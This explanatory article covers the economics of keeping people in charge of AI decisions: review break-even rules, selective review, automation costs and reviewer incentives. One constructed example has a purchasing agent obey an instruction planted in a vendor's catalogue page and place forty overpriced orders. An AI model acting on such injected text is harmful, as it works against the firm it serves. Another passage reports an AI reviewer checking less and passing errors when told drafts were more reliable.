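# Whether firms keep human oversight of AI decisions as automation advances

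## What does it mean for a firm to keep a human over an AI's decisions?

Companies now let AI systems make or propose many of their routine decisions, such as whether to approve a card payment, pay an invoice, reject an insurance claim or reorder supplies. For each kind of decision, the firm must also decide what its people will still do. They might approve every decision before it takes effect, watch for odd cases, check the totals once a month, or do nothing. Every option costs money, because reviewers draw wages and mistakes that nobody reviews lead to refunds, complaints and sometimes lawsuits.

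Human oversight is a person's power and actual effort to check, correct or stop an AI's decisions. A clerk who reads every output but may not change any of them is not providing oversight, and neither is a manager who could halt the system but never looks at it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that a firm has to deliberately assign people to oversight, train them and give them time. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, write that individual overseers need the ability to change the outcome, the knowledge of when and how to do so, control over their own conduct, and the intention to reduce the risk. A diagram of the process would not show whether a reviewer has that intention, and she may well lack it if her bonus depends on how many cases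 she clears.

### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case and produces a decision. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, like a credit officer who must sign off on every business loan the AI recommends. A person *on* the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, like a fraud analyst who lets card payments go through but stops suspicious ones. A person *over* the loop sets rules and reviews overall results, like a purchasing manager who lets an AI order supplies up to a spending limit and reads through the orders at the end of the month.

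Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) write in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that each form of oversight tends to fail in its own way. Approving every case turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people watching for exceptions lose attention, and a review of totals finds harm late. In an example they construct, a purchasing agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) is allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. It reads a vendor's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, complies, and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

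Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that having a human *in* the loop differs in kind, not degree, from having one *on* the loop. They call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. A system with a gate acts only if an employee approves, while one with a switch might give the employee a minute to veto. The two screens might look nearly identical, but if the employee is at lunch, the first system waits and the second goes ahead. The difference affects cost because only a gate needs a human action for every decision.

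They go further and reserve the word "oversight" for people outside the decision chain, including those who set the rules in advance. In their view, an approver is part of the process and so badly placed to judge it, although the same person may both approve and oversee. This definition is probably too strict for studying what firms pay for. A credit officer who reads the files and refuses the bad loans is using real power and effort, whatever her position in the chain. But they are right to warn that having an approval step doesn't prove that anyone examined the decision.

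### Doing the work, checking it, signing it off

Suppose an accounts department buys an AI to process invoices. The AI handles typed invoices from regular suppliers, and two clerks enter the handwritten ones. This is partial automation, in which the AI does part of a task and people do the rest. The clerks do residual work rather than oversight, since they would enter the same invoices even if the AI never made a mistake. An auditor oversees the AI by comparing its entries with the scanned originals and correcting the wrong ones. The finance director releases the day's payments with one click, without opening any of them. A survey could count all four people as "in the loop", although only the auditor checks the AI's work.

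Gaube and colleagues separate work from oversight by distinguishing a "task layer" from an "oversight layer." In their hospital example, the doctors who use an AI tool to interpret head scans are in the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits the resulting diagnoses is in the oversight layer.

A person can sign off on an automated decision while barely checking it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a program at the American health insurer Cigna compared each claim with a list of approved pairings of test and illness, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that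 its doctors rejected claims without examining them. If the documents describe the practice accurately, the signatures were not oversight. Under British data-protection law, the regulator, the ICO, similarly treats a decision as solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved in it.

### When a review pays

Suppose a firm reviews only to avoid losses. Four quantities then settle the matter. The error rate, *p*, is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. *L* is the loss that one error causes, and *c* is the cost of one review, most of which is verification cost, the time and money needed to establish whether one output is right. A review prevents a loss only if the decision was wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *L*. It pays when

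*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a review costs $4, and reviewers catch half of the errors. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10, so the firm keeps its reviewers. If a better model errs in 0.2% of cases, a review saves an average of $1, so the firm drops it. The break-even error rate is 0.8%, or one decision in 125. The reviewers are equally skilled and cost the same in both cases, so the firm lets them go only because the AI improved.

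*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a version of the rule based on the errors that remain after review. Accepting an output unseen costs *pL* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*, where *r* is the chance that the output is still wrong after review. If reviewers never introduce errors, *r* equals *p*(1 − *d*) and the two rules are the same. Lonkar's version also covers reviewers who make correct outputs wrong, which matters more as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the reviewers in the example fix one decision in a thousand. If they also make about one correct decision in a thousand wrong, review doesn't lower the error rate and isn't worth paying for.

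*L* is the loss to the firm alone. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a denial from its matching system. Even if every appeal succeeded, the insurer could expect to repay only $17.50 for each wrongly refused $350 test, while processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. A firm that weighs only its own losses will therefore review less than its customers would want, unless liability or regulation makes it bear their losses.

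The catch rate need not stay put either. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to check. In his example it takes five minutes on average to find a defect that is there, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that slips through. Checking stops paying once the error rate falls below 5 / (600 − 10), about 0.85%. Above that rate a sensible worker searches until the chance of a remaining defect is down to 0.85%, then stops. Finished work contains the same share of defects whether the AI's drafts are wrong 10% of the time or 2% of the time, so a better AI makes the work faster and not cleaner. The implied catch rate drops from about 92% to about 58% without anyone becoming careless. (Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare is a further difficulty.)

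This assumes that the firm knows *p*, which it can learn only by checking. Lijo calculates that 352 drafts in a row would have to pass inspection before a firm could be 95% confident that the error rate was under his 0.85% threshold. For a stricter threshold of one error in a thousand, Lonkar puts the figure at about 2,995 clean cases, assuming the cases are independent. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts it was checking were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but a manager who believes a vendor's inflated accuracy claim could also check too little.

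The simple rule also treats each error as a separate event, but the purchasing agent's forty bad orders were not separate. In a model by Darapaneni and colleagues, the expected harm of an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If that harm starts at 80% of the cost of a review and errors do not spread, the firm should review nothing. If errors spread enough that full autonomy multiplies the harm per action by 2.5, the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of actions. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and note that nobody has estimated its parameters, so the exact percentage means little. Still, a firm whose AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone checks should be cautious about applying the break-even rule case by case.

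### Checking only the doubtful cases

Error rates can vary a lot around an average of 0.2%. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, and errors tend to be concentrated where confidence is low. If the least confident 10% of cases contain 80% of the errors, the error rate among them is 1.6%, and reviewing one is worth $8, twice what it costs. Reviewing one of the other cases is worth about $0.22. Averaged over all decisions, reviewing only the least confident 10% costs $0.40 per decision and saves $0.80, so the firm gains by keeping a person to review those cases instead of ending human review.

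| Average per decision | AI errs in 2% of cases | AI errs in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | saves $10.00, costs $4.00 | saves $1.00, costs $4.00 |
| Review the doubtful tenth | saves $8.00, costs $0.40 | saves $0.80, costs $0.40 |

If the scores are this good, selective review is the better policy even at the 2% error rate, with a net gain of $7.60 per decision compared with $6.00 for reviewing everything. So a firm may cut 90% of its reviews long before the AI is accurate enough to go unchecked. If errors stay equally concentrated, selective review also stops paying for itself once the overall error rate falls below 0.1%.

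*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a firm with a fixed number of reviews does best to spend them on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that extra reviews bring diminishing returns. A firm can also decide how many cases to review by capping the share of errors it is willing to miss. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives a method for auditing as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape review close to that cap, even when the confidence scores are poor. The guarantee holds only if the auditor is always right. At the 0.2% error rate, a million decisions would contain 2,000 errors. If 1,600 of those were in files that reviewers opened, the 50% catch rate used above means they would fix 800 and overlook 800, and the remaining 400 would never be reviewed.

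Those unseen errors are the weak point, because an AI can be confidently wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related case in the American food-assistance programme, where the AI searches for errors in benefit cases but does not decide them. When it flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone met the study's target in 17 jurisdictions. Combining this with ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, met it in 25. Checking some cases that look fine therefore seems worth continuing, and it also lets a firm test whether its confidence scores are still reliable.

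### Lasting and transitional reasons

Saving money on errors is only one motive for keeping a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human, and several, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs, have nothing to do with accuracy. For a firm, five reasons matter most:

- Unresolved errors: the AI still makes mistakes that a person would catch. When Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud, an audit found 93% of the accusations wrong where no person had reviewed them and 44% wrong where one had.
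- Liability: if a decision ends in court, the firm may be better off if a competent person took care over it.
- Legal duty: a statute or regulator may require a person whatever the break-even rule implies.
- Trust: customers, or the firm's own managers, may not accept a decision that no person stands behind.
- Fallback: when the AI fails, somebody has to be able to take over the work.

An arrangement is lasting if the reason for it still holds as the AI gets better and cheaper, and transitional if the reason weakens. Error correction looks transitional on the arithmetic above, because its value falls in proportion to *p*. Cheaper AI also weakens the case for a human reviewer, since a firm can buy an AI reviewer, a second system that approves or blocks what the first one proposes, and compare its price and catch rate with a person's. But the value of review may not fall, because firms tend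 to give a more reliable system larger decisions. If *L* rises tenfold while *p* falls tenfold, a review is worth the same as before.

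## When is it cheaper to leave part of a task to people?

The break-even rule takes the AI's error rate as given, but firms can often lower it by paying for a larger model or by training the model on more examples of their own work. At some point the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves, and a firm that only wants to keep costs down will stop there and pay people to do the rest.

Economists usually analyse automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk types in invoices, chases missing ones and answers suppliers' questions, and software might take over only the typing. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, describes a 2019 version of this approach by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take some tasks away from people while innovation creates new ones for them. Firms can also automate part of a task, so they have to choose how much of each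 task to automate, though much of this literature assumes that a machine either does a task or doesn't.

### What the last few per cent cost

A March 2026 study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, turns that choice into a question of how much accuracy to buy. Suppose a task costs *W* in wages, a share *v* of the work consists of looking at things, and the AI saves a share *s* of that looking. The firm then pays

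*W* × (1 − *v* × *s*) + *K*,

where *K* is the cost of building and running the AI. Greater accuracy raises both *s* and *K*. The firm automates the looking fully if each gain in accuracy is worth its price all the way up to the standard of an ordinary worker. If the gains stop being worth it sooner, it automates partially, and if even a basic system costs more than it saves, it doesn't automate.

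To estimate how fast the cost of accuracy rises, the researchers took an image model that had already learned 500 kinds of object and trained it further in 80 settings, varying the amount of data, the model size and the number of categories. By their fitted curve, a small system that sorts images into two categories saves 80.4% of the labour, and four times the data and a hundred times the training computation raise that to only 91.1%. With 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35.1% to 75.1%, so the saving on a harder task starts much lower but keeps growing for longer with extra spending.

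The study uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an answer is, to convert accuracy into labour saved. If an X-ray could show any of eight equally likely conditions, a doctor needs three yes-or-no questions to identify the condition, because each question halves the list. An AI that narrows the list to two leaves her one question. It has removed two thirds of the uncertainty, and the study assumes it has saved two thirds of her time. More exactly, *s* is the uncertainty the AI removes divided by the uncertainty an ordinary worker would remove. The researchers cite psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose as entropy rose. But those experiments mostly timed quick reactions and reading, and a doctor who receives a shortlist may still want to look over the whole image before trusting it.

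The researchers surveyed 3,778 people about visual tasks in jobs they were familiar with, covering 461 tasks in 263 occupations. They analysed the 420 tasks with complete wage and employment figures. Respondents estimated how often a typical worker gets each task wrong, and these estimates set the accuracy standard for the AI. If every firm builds its own system, people keep about 89% of the pay for the visual work that AI could technically do. AI can profitably replace the other 11%, with 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation.

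Rising accuracy costs explain only some of that 89%. The study also includes about $3.5 million per system for engineers over five years, before any data or computing, extrapolated from one IBM forecasting project. Few firms have enough visual work to justify this cost, and more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing. Most of the work left to people therefore stays with them because of the engineering cost. If coding agents made the engineering much cheaper, the 11% would rise even without better vision models.

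### Sharing the bill

Firms can also split the cost of an AI system. In this illustration with invented numbers, a task costs each firm $100,000 a year in labour, and the AI saves a share of that equal to its accuracy. A system with 90% accuracy costs $10,000 a year, one with 99% costs $50,000, and one with 99.9% costs $250,000. The table shows each firm's total cost, which is its share of the system's cost plus wages for the remaining work.

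| Accuracy of the system | One firm alone | Ten firms sharing | A thousand firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $20,000 | $11,000 | $10,010 |
| 99% | $51,000 | $6,000 | $1,050 |
| 99.9% | $250,100 | $25,100 | $350 |

A firm on its own does best with the 90% system, which leaves $10,000 of work to people. Moving up to 99% would save it another $9,000 in wages but cost another $40,000. If firms share the cost, moving to 99% is worthwhile for a group of at least five, and moving on to 99.9% for a group of at least 223. A group of ten therefore chooses 99%, and a group of a thousand chooses 99.9%. Each of the thousand firms has $100 of human work left, so their combined wage bill for the task falls from $100 million to $100,000.

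The vision study finds the same pattern. When all the firms in an industry group share a system, AI replaces 96.7% of the exposed pay. When the whole American economy shares one, the figure is 99.6%, of which 95.8 points come from full automation. People keep 0.4%. (Visual work is a small part of most jobs, so even this comes to less than 4% of all pay.)

The researchers nonetheless conclude that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome, whereas others argue that competition makes human review unstable. The researchers' figures support their conclusion mainly in the case where firms build alone. They treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, and note that shared services for particular industries were generally not yet available. But firms can already rent general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which spread the cost of development over all their customers.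 A firm can't so easily share the cost of connecting a model to its own records and unusual cases, and this could keep some firms closer to the first column of the table than to the last.

The conclusion holds up better for hard tasks. With systems shared across an industry group, AI takes over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation, because screeners sort images into only a handful of categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two tasks that involve identifying animals or plants from some 250 categories. AI takes over less than half of that time and never fully automates either task.

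The illustration also favours the AI by assuming that the leftover cases take no longer than the rest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the exceptions cost more than average. If the hardest 10% of cases used to take 40% of the labour, the 90% system leaves $40,000 of work to people instead of $10,000. Harder leftovers keep more people employed for now, but they also give firms more reason to automate those cases. If the hardest 1% took 10% of the labour, two firms sharing the cost would already prefer the 99% system.

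### Do falling prices flatten the curve?

In the illustration, a tenfold fall in the price of AI has the same effect as finding nine partners. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and Roodman (2026) puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023 in *The plunging price of thought*. If the price of all three systems fell at these rates, the lone firm would move to 99% within a year and to 99.9% within about two to three and a half years. A single price cut can be enough for the move to 99%. OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, as Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

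These are prices for running a model, though, which in the vision study costs little compared with engineers and data. A firm that trains its own model may not benefit much either. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of AI output and the rent for the chips that produce it moved in opposite directions in 2026. If that continues, it favours buying from a shared service over building alone, and people keep the smallest part of the task when firms use a shared service.

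Lower prices don't flatten the curve, either. If every system becomes ten times cheaper, the 99.9% system still costs five times as much as the 99% one, and the firm moves further up the curve before it stops. The curve seems to have stayed steep near the top. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models offered 90% of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost.

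How much of a task firms leave to people therefore depends largely on whether the required accuracy stays the same. The vision study sets it at an ordinary worker's error rate. Meeting a fixed standard gets cheaper every year, so the share left to people should shrink. If customers or rivals keep raising the standard, a firm has to keep paying for the best models and may keep leaving the hardest part to people.

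Limited computing power could preserve some human work even where AI is better at it. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, argues that firms short of computing power gain most by using it where AI's advantage over people is largest and paying people to do the rest. This reason to keep people would weaken as computing became plentiful, but full automation might still come slowly. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which AI improves as data accumulates. In cases where the economy eventually becomes fully automated, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law in time. For example, if the share halves between year 20 and year 40, it takes until about year 80 to halve again.

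### When automation makes the rest more valuable

In the vision study, people and AI are substitutes, and people keep the parts of a task that are too expensive to automate. People and AI can also be complements, in which case better AI makes the human part more valuable.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction, or estimating what is likely, and judgment, or deciding how much each outcome matters. Suppose an AI estimates a 3% chance that a $200 card payment is fraudulent. Approving it costs the bank $6 on average. Blocking it has a 97% chance of offending a genuine customer. If the bank puts the cost of that offence at $5, blocking costs $4.85 on average and is the better choice. At $10, blocking costs $9.70 and the bank should approve the payment. A more accurate fraud estimate wouldn't help the bank choose between $5 and $10. As predictions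 get cheaper, firms base more decisions on them, and so need more judgment.

A manager doesn't have to make that judgment case by case. Once she has settled on $10, software can apply the figure to a million payments without her reviewing each one. A person stays involved in individual decisions only where nobody can specify in advance how much the outcomes matter. Gans thinks judgment can remain a bottleneck in professional services, medicine and management, while clerical workers may face more direct displacement.

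Tasks can also complement each other in a different way, when a failure in one spoils the others. Economists call this the "O-ring" model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993, and *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to AI. In their model, the value of a worker's output is the qualities of all her tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task depends on how much time she gives it. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

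Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. A worker with nine hours who does all three tasks herself produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine does one task at a quality of only 2, she can spend four and a half hours on each of the others, and output is 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5. Output rises by half even though the machine is a third worse at its task than she was. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that partial automation can raise wages for this reason. However, the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time is a strong one, since a lawyer with three times as long to read a contract will probably not read it three times as well.

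The same arithmetic shows roughly when the firm would replace the worker. If machines do two of the tasks at a quality of 3, she spends all nine hours on the last one and output is 81. Replacing her with a third machine would cut output to 27, so her presence is worth 54 units. Its value peaks at 108 units when the machines reach a quality of 6, then falls to 64 at a quality of 8 and to zero at 9. If her wage is worth 30 units and the third machine is free, the firm lets her go when the machines reach about 8.6. Imas adds that automating the last remaining task is especially attractive because only then can a firm stop paying the wage. A human role that looks secure while AI improves could therefore end suddenly.

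Some tasks stay with people because separating them from the rest of the job is expensive. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI for two years. A routine call could turn delicate without warning, and a senior manager said that switching between AI and human would cost too much in coordination. By contrast, travel agents' bookings were easy to separate from the rest of their work, and their employment has fallen more than 60% from its dot-com peak. Tasks can also stay with people because workers learn from doing them. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at the tasks it can't. Automating the first few tasks therefore adds little, while automating the rest adds more.

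Even when every step of a task has to be right, a firm may save time by giving AI a step it often gets wrong. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final output. In its example, a person would need 25, 6 and 8 units of time to do three steps by hand, and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm chooses the quicker option for each step separately, a person does the first two and checks the AI's work on the third, which takes 35.4 units in total. If the AI does all three, it gets everything right in only 26% of attempts, but each check of the final output takes 4 units, so repeating the whole chain until the result passes takes an average of 15.6. This is the quickest arrangement, even though the AI gets the second step wrong 70% of the time.

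If the rest of the workflow stays the same, a more reliable AI can add steps to such a chain but not remove any. Demirer and colleagues also found that in documented business processes, the steps AI carries out are next to each other far more often than chance would produce, which fits the model. However, the saving depends on the generous assumption that the checker recognises every failed attempt from the final output, with no more effort than checking the last step alone would take. If the AI fetched the wrong data for a report, a person who reads only the report may not notice, and some of the saving would then come from leaving errors undetected.

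### Why the work left over is not yet oversight

The person at the end of such a chain oversees the AI, since she can reject its output, but the people who remain in the vision study's model do not. In its radiology example, the AI might first sort scans into normal and abnormal, leaving the finer decisions to radiologists. If the AI sorts a scan with a tumour as normal, a radiologist may never open it, because nobody checks the AI's part of the task. The model has no term for reviewing the AI's decisions. It also treats a task as fully automated once the AI makes as few errors as a typical worker, which can still be many.

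Oversight is a separate expense, and its share of the total cost changes as AI gets cheaper. Suppose that checking a case costs the firms in the table a tenth as much as doing it by hand. The lone firm with the 90% system would pay $9,000 to check the AI's work, on top of the $20,000 it already spends. A firm in the thousand-member group would pay $9,990, on top of $350. Checking would be almost its only expense, and so an obvious place to look for savings. It might still be worth the money, because all thousand firms rely on the same system and a mistake in it would affect them all.

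## Why are human reviewers harder to motivate as AI errs less?

The calculations so far assume that a firm gets the checking it pays for. But a reviewer decides how closely to look at each case, and her employer often can't tell a careful approval from a careless one. When the AI is right 999 times in 1,000, both lead to the same result almost every time. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (the firm) depends on an agent (the reviewer) whose effort it can't see. The problem long predates AI, but a more accurate AI makes it worse because the reviewer's effort makes a difference less often.

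### Who gets the final say

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a firm should let an employee or an AI make the final decision. In one of their examples, a haulage company has to choose a route for a long-haul truck, and the best route is worth *B* to the company. The driver prefers a route that passes a friend's town at lunchtime, but that route is worth only α*B* to the company. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how closely her interests match her employer's. Picking a route blindly would be worse for both the company and the driver than not sending the truck.

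The AI finds the best route with probability *E* and otherwise finds nothing. The driver finds a route with probability *e*, which stands for her effort, and each increase in effort costs her more than the last. If the AI has the final say, the company earns on average

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

If the driver lacks the final say, her search matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens in a share 1 − *E* of cases. If her favourite route is worth *b* to her, the reward for extra effort is (1 − *E*) × *b*, which shrinks as the AI improves. If she has the final say, her search also matters when the AI has found the best route, because she can overrule it. The AI's route is worth only β*b* to her, where β (beta) is at most 1, so the reward for extra effort is (1 − β*E*) × *b*. She works at least as hard as she would without the final say, but her effort still falls as the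 AI improves.

If *B* and *b* are 1, α is 0.9 and the driver's cost of effort is *e*²/2, she chooses *e* = 1 − *E* when the AI decides, and the company earns *E* + 0.9(1 − *E*)². With no AI (*E* = 0), the company earns 0.9. As the AI improves, earnings first fall, to about 0.72 at *E* = 0.44, then rise, passing 0.9 only once *E* exceeds 0.89. With an AI that finds the best route 80% of the time, the company earns 0.84, less than with no AI, because the driver searches only a fifth as hard.

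How far earnings fall depends on how well the driver does without AI. In this special case, she always finds a route without it. If a route were worth half as much to her, she would find one only half the time without AI, and the company would earn *E* + 0.45(1 − *E*)², which rises as the AI improves. With this cost of effort, a better AI can hurt the company only if the driver would succeed more than about 56% of the time without AI. The case for holding AI back therefore applies to work that people already do well.

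Giving the driver the final say can limit the damage. Suppose the AI finds the best route half the time, and that route is worth half as much to the driver as her favourite. The company then earns about 0.80 if she decides and 0.73 if the AI does. It should let the AI decide once *E* passes 0.875.

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, according to who decides and whether the firm wants the best AI available.

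| | Firm wants a better AI | Firm prefers a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the final say | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Employee has the final say | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

A firm with a nearly perfect AI uses it to replace people. A firm with a weak AI keeps its employees in charge and welcomes every improvement in the AI, provided the employees share its aims and don't slacken much as the AI improves. If employees do slacken, a firm that lets the AI decide may choose an unreliable AI, one less capable than it could have had, while a firm that lets people decide may choose an antagonistic AI, whose suggestions they dislike enough to search harder for their own. If the haulage company replaces half of the AI's suggestions with routes worth 0.9 to the company and nothing to the driver, her effort rises from 0.75 to about 0.88 and the company's earnings from 0.80 to about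 0.85. The company would still do better with no AI.

Other papers reach similar conclusions in different ways. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better algorithm can lower the combined output of human and machine. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) considers workers who act in sequence and can see whether the person before them did the work. Anyone who sees a colleague shirk will shirk too, and fear of starting this chain keeps everybody working. An AI that always does its part would stop the chain, so workers have less reason to fear starting one. The firm may therefore leave some of its AI capacity unused, and would choose an AI that sometimes shirks if it could.

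In the basic version of the model by Athey and colleagues, the AI never gives a wrong answer. It finds either the best option or none, so an employee who steps in when it finds none is a fallback rather than a reviewer. A reviewer has a harder job because a wrong output can look just like a right one until she checks it.

### Paying for correct results

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon study that job in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). According to a summary by Wharton, where both are professors, they find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI gets more reliable. A firm may then delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of the result, which they call incentive collapse.

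In their model, the AI errs with probability *p*, and the reviewer chooses her effort *e*, which costs her the equivalent of *e*²/2 in money. In the simplest case, *e* is also the share of errors she catches, so the final output is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *e*). If the firm pays her a bonus *R* for every correct output, a small increase in effort raises her chance of the bonus by *p* times that increase, so she stops where *Rp* = *e*. To keep her catching half of the errors, the firm has to offer *R* = 0.5/*p*.

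The firm pays this bonus for nearly every case, including all those the AI got right on its own. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus is 50 and the reviewer earns it 99.5% of the time, so a review costs the firm 49.75 on average. Review prevents an error in 0.5% of cases, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs the firm at least 49.75 / 0.005 = 9,950. If the firm could see the reviewer's effort, it would pay her only 0.125, the cost of that effort, and review would be worthwhile if an error cost at least 25.

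| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct output | Loss per error that justifies review, effort hidden | The same, effort visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 9,950 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999,500 | 250 |

The threshold in the last column follows the ordinary break-even rule, rising tenfold each time errors become ten times rarer. When the firm can't see effort, the threshold rises about a hundredfold, because the bonus also rises tenfold. Suppose a review with a 50% catch rate costs $4, as in the earlier invoice example, so that one unit is worth $32. At an error rate of 0.1%, a firm that could see effort would review wherever an error costs more than $8,000. A firm that can pay only for correct results would review only where an error costs more than about $32 million, and it would have to pay its reviewers $16,000 for each correct output. No firm would pay that much,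 so it would stop paying for vigilance, though it might keep the approval step.

Checking only a random sample of outputs doesn't reduce the average pay reviewers need. If the firm verifies one output in ten and pays only for those, the bonus has to be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues show that under every linear scheme, in which each correct output adds a fixed amount to expected pay, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Under more elaborate rules, including targets for overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers, pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but the proven minimum is far lower. For reviewers who don't mind risk, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this minimum triples, whereas the linear one rises a hundredfold.

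The proof of the general result also relies on the firm using one pay rule for all error rates. A firm that rewrites the contract as its AI improves can do better. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs that has no errors left after review, and nothing for any other batch. The reviewer would again choose to catch half of the errors, about 61% of her batches would be error-free, and her pay would average 0.50 per case. At an error rate of 1%, batches of 100 with a bonus of about 82 would also cost 0.50 per case. But the firm would have to know the error rate and find out whether every output in the batch was right, which is the work it hired the reviewer to do. Some errors are discovered later through complaints and refunds, so the scheme is more plausible for payments than for insurance denials that few patients appeal. Even then, a reviewer who worked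 as hard as the firm wanted would earn nothing for about four batches in ten.

Making inspection faster or easier also helps, as Cachon recommends in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. If a better screen halves the effort of checking, it halves the required bonus at every error rate. But the bonus still rises tenfold each time errors become ten times rarer, so further improvements in the AI offset the saving.

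Knowing where the AI is weak helps more. Suppose the AI errs in 1% of cases, and reviewers can recognise in advance the tenth of cases that contains all the errors. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so the loss that justifies a review drops from 9,950 to 95, and the other cases need no reviewer. This is why Bastani and Cachon prefer an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others to one that is uniformly reliable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that people reduce their effort when the AI gives a confident prediction. The best policy they identify is a form of the selective review described earlier.

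### Planted test cases

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm force the AI to give wrong answers in a small, random share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. She knows the share but not which cases are affected. Her reward for effort then depends on how many errors the firm plants, not on how many the AI makes on its own.

Suppose the firm plants errors in 5% of cases and pays the reviewer 10 for each planted error she corrects. Extra effort then earns her 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times the increase in her catch rate. She therefore catches half of all errors, since she can't tell planted errors from real ones. She earns the bonus in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases, which costs the firm an average of 0.25 per case, however rarely the AI errs. This is twice what the firm would pay if it could see her effort. When the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, review becomes worthwhile once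 an uncorrected error would lose the firm 500, instead of 999,500, before counting the cost of planting errors.

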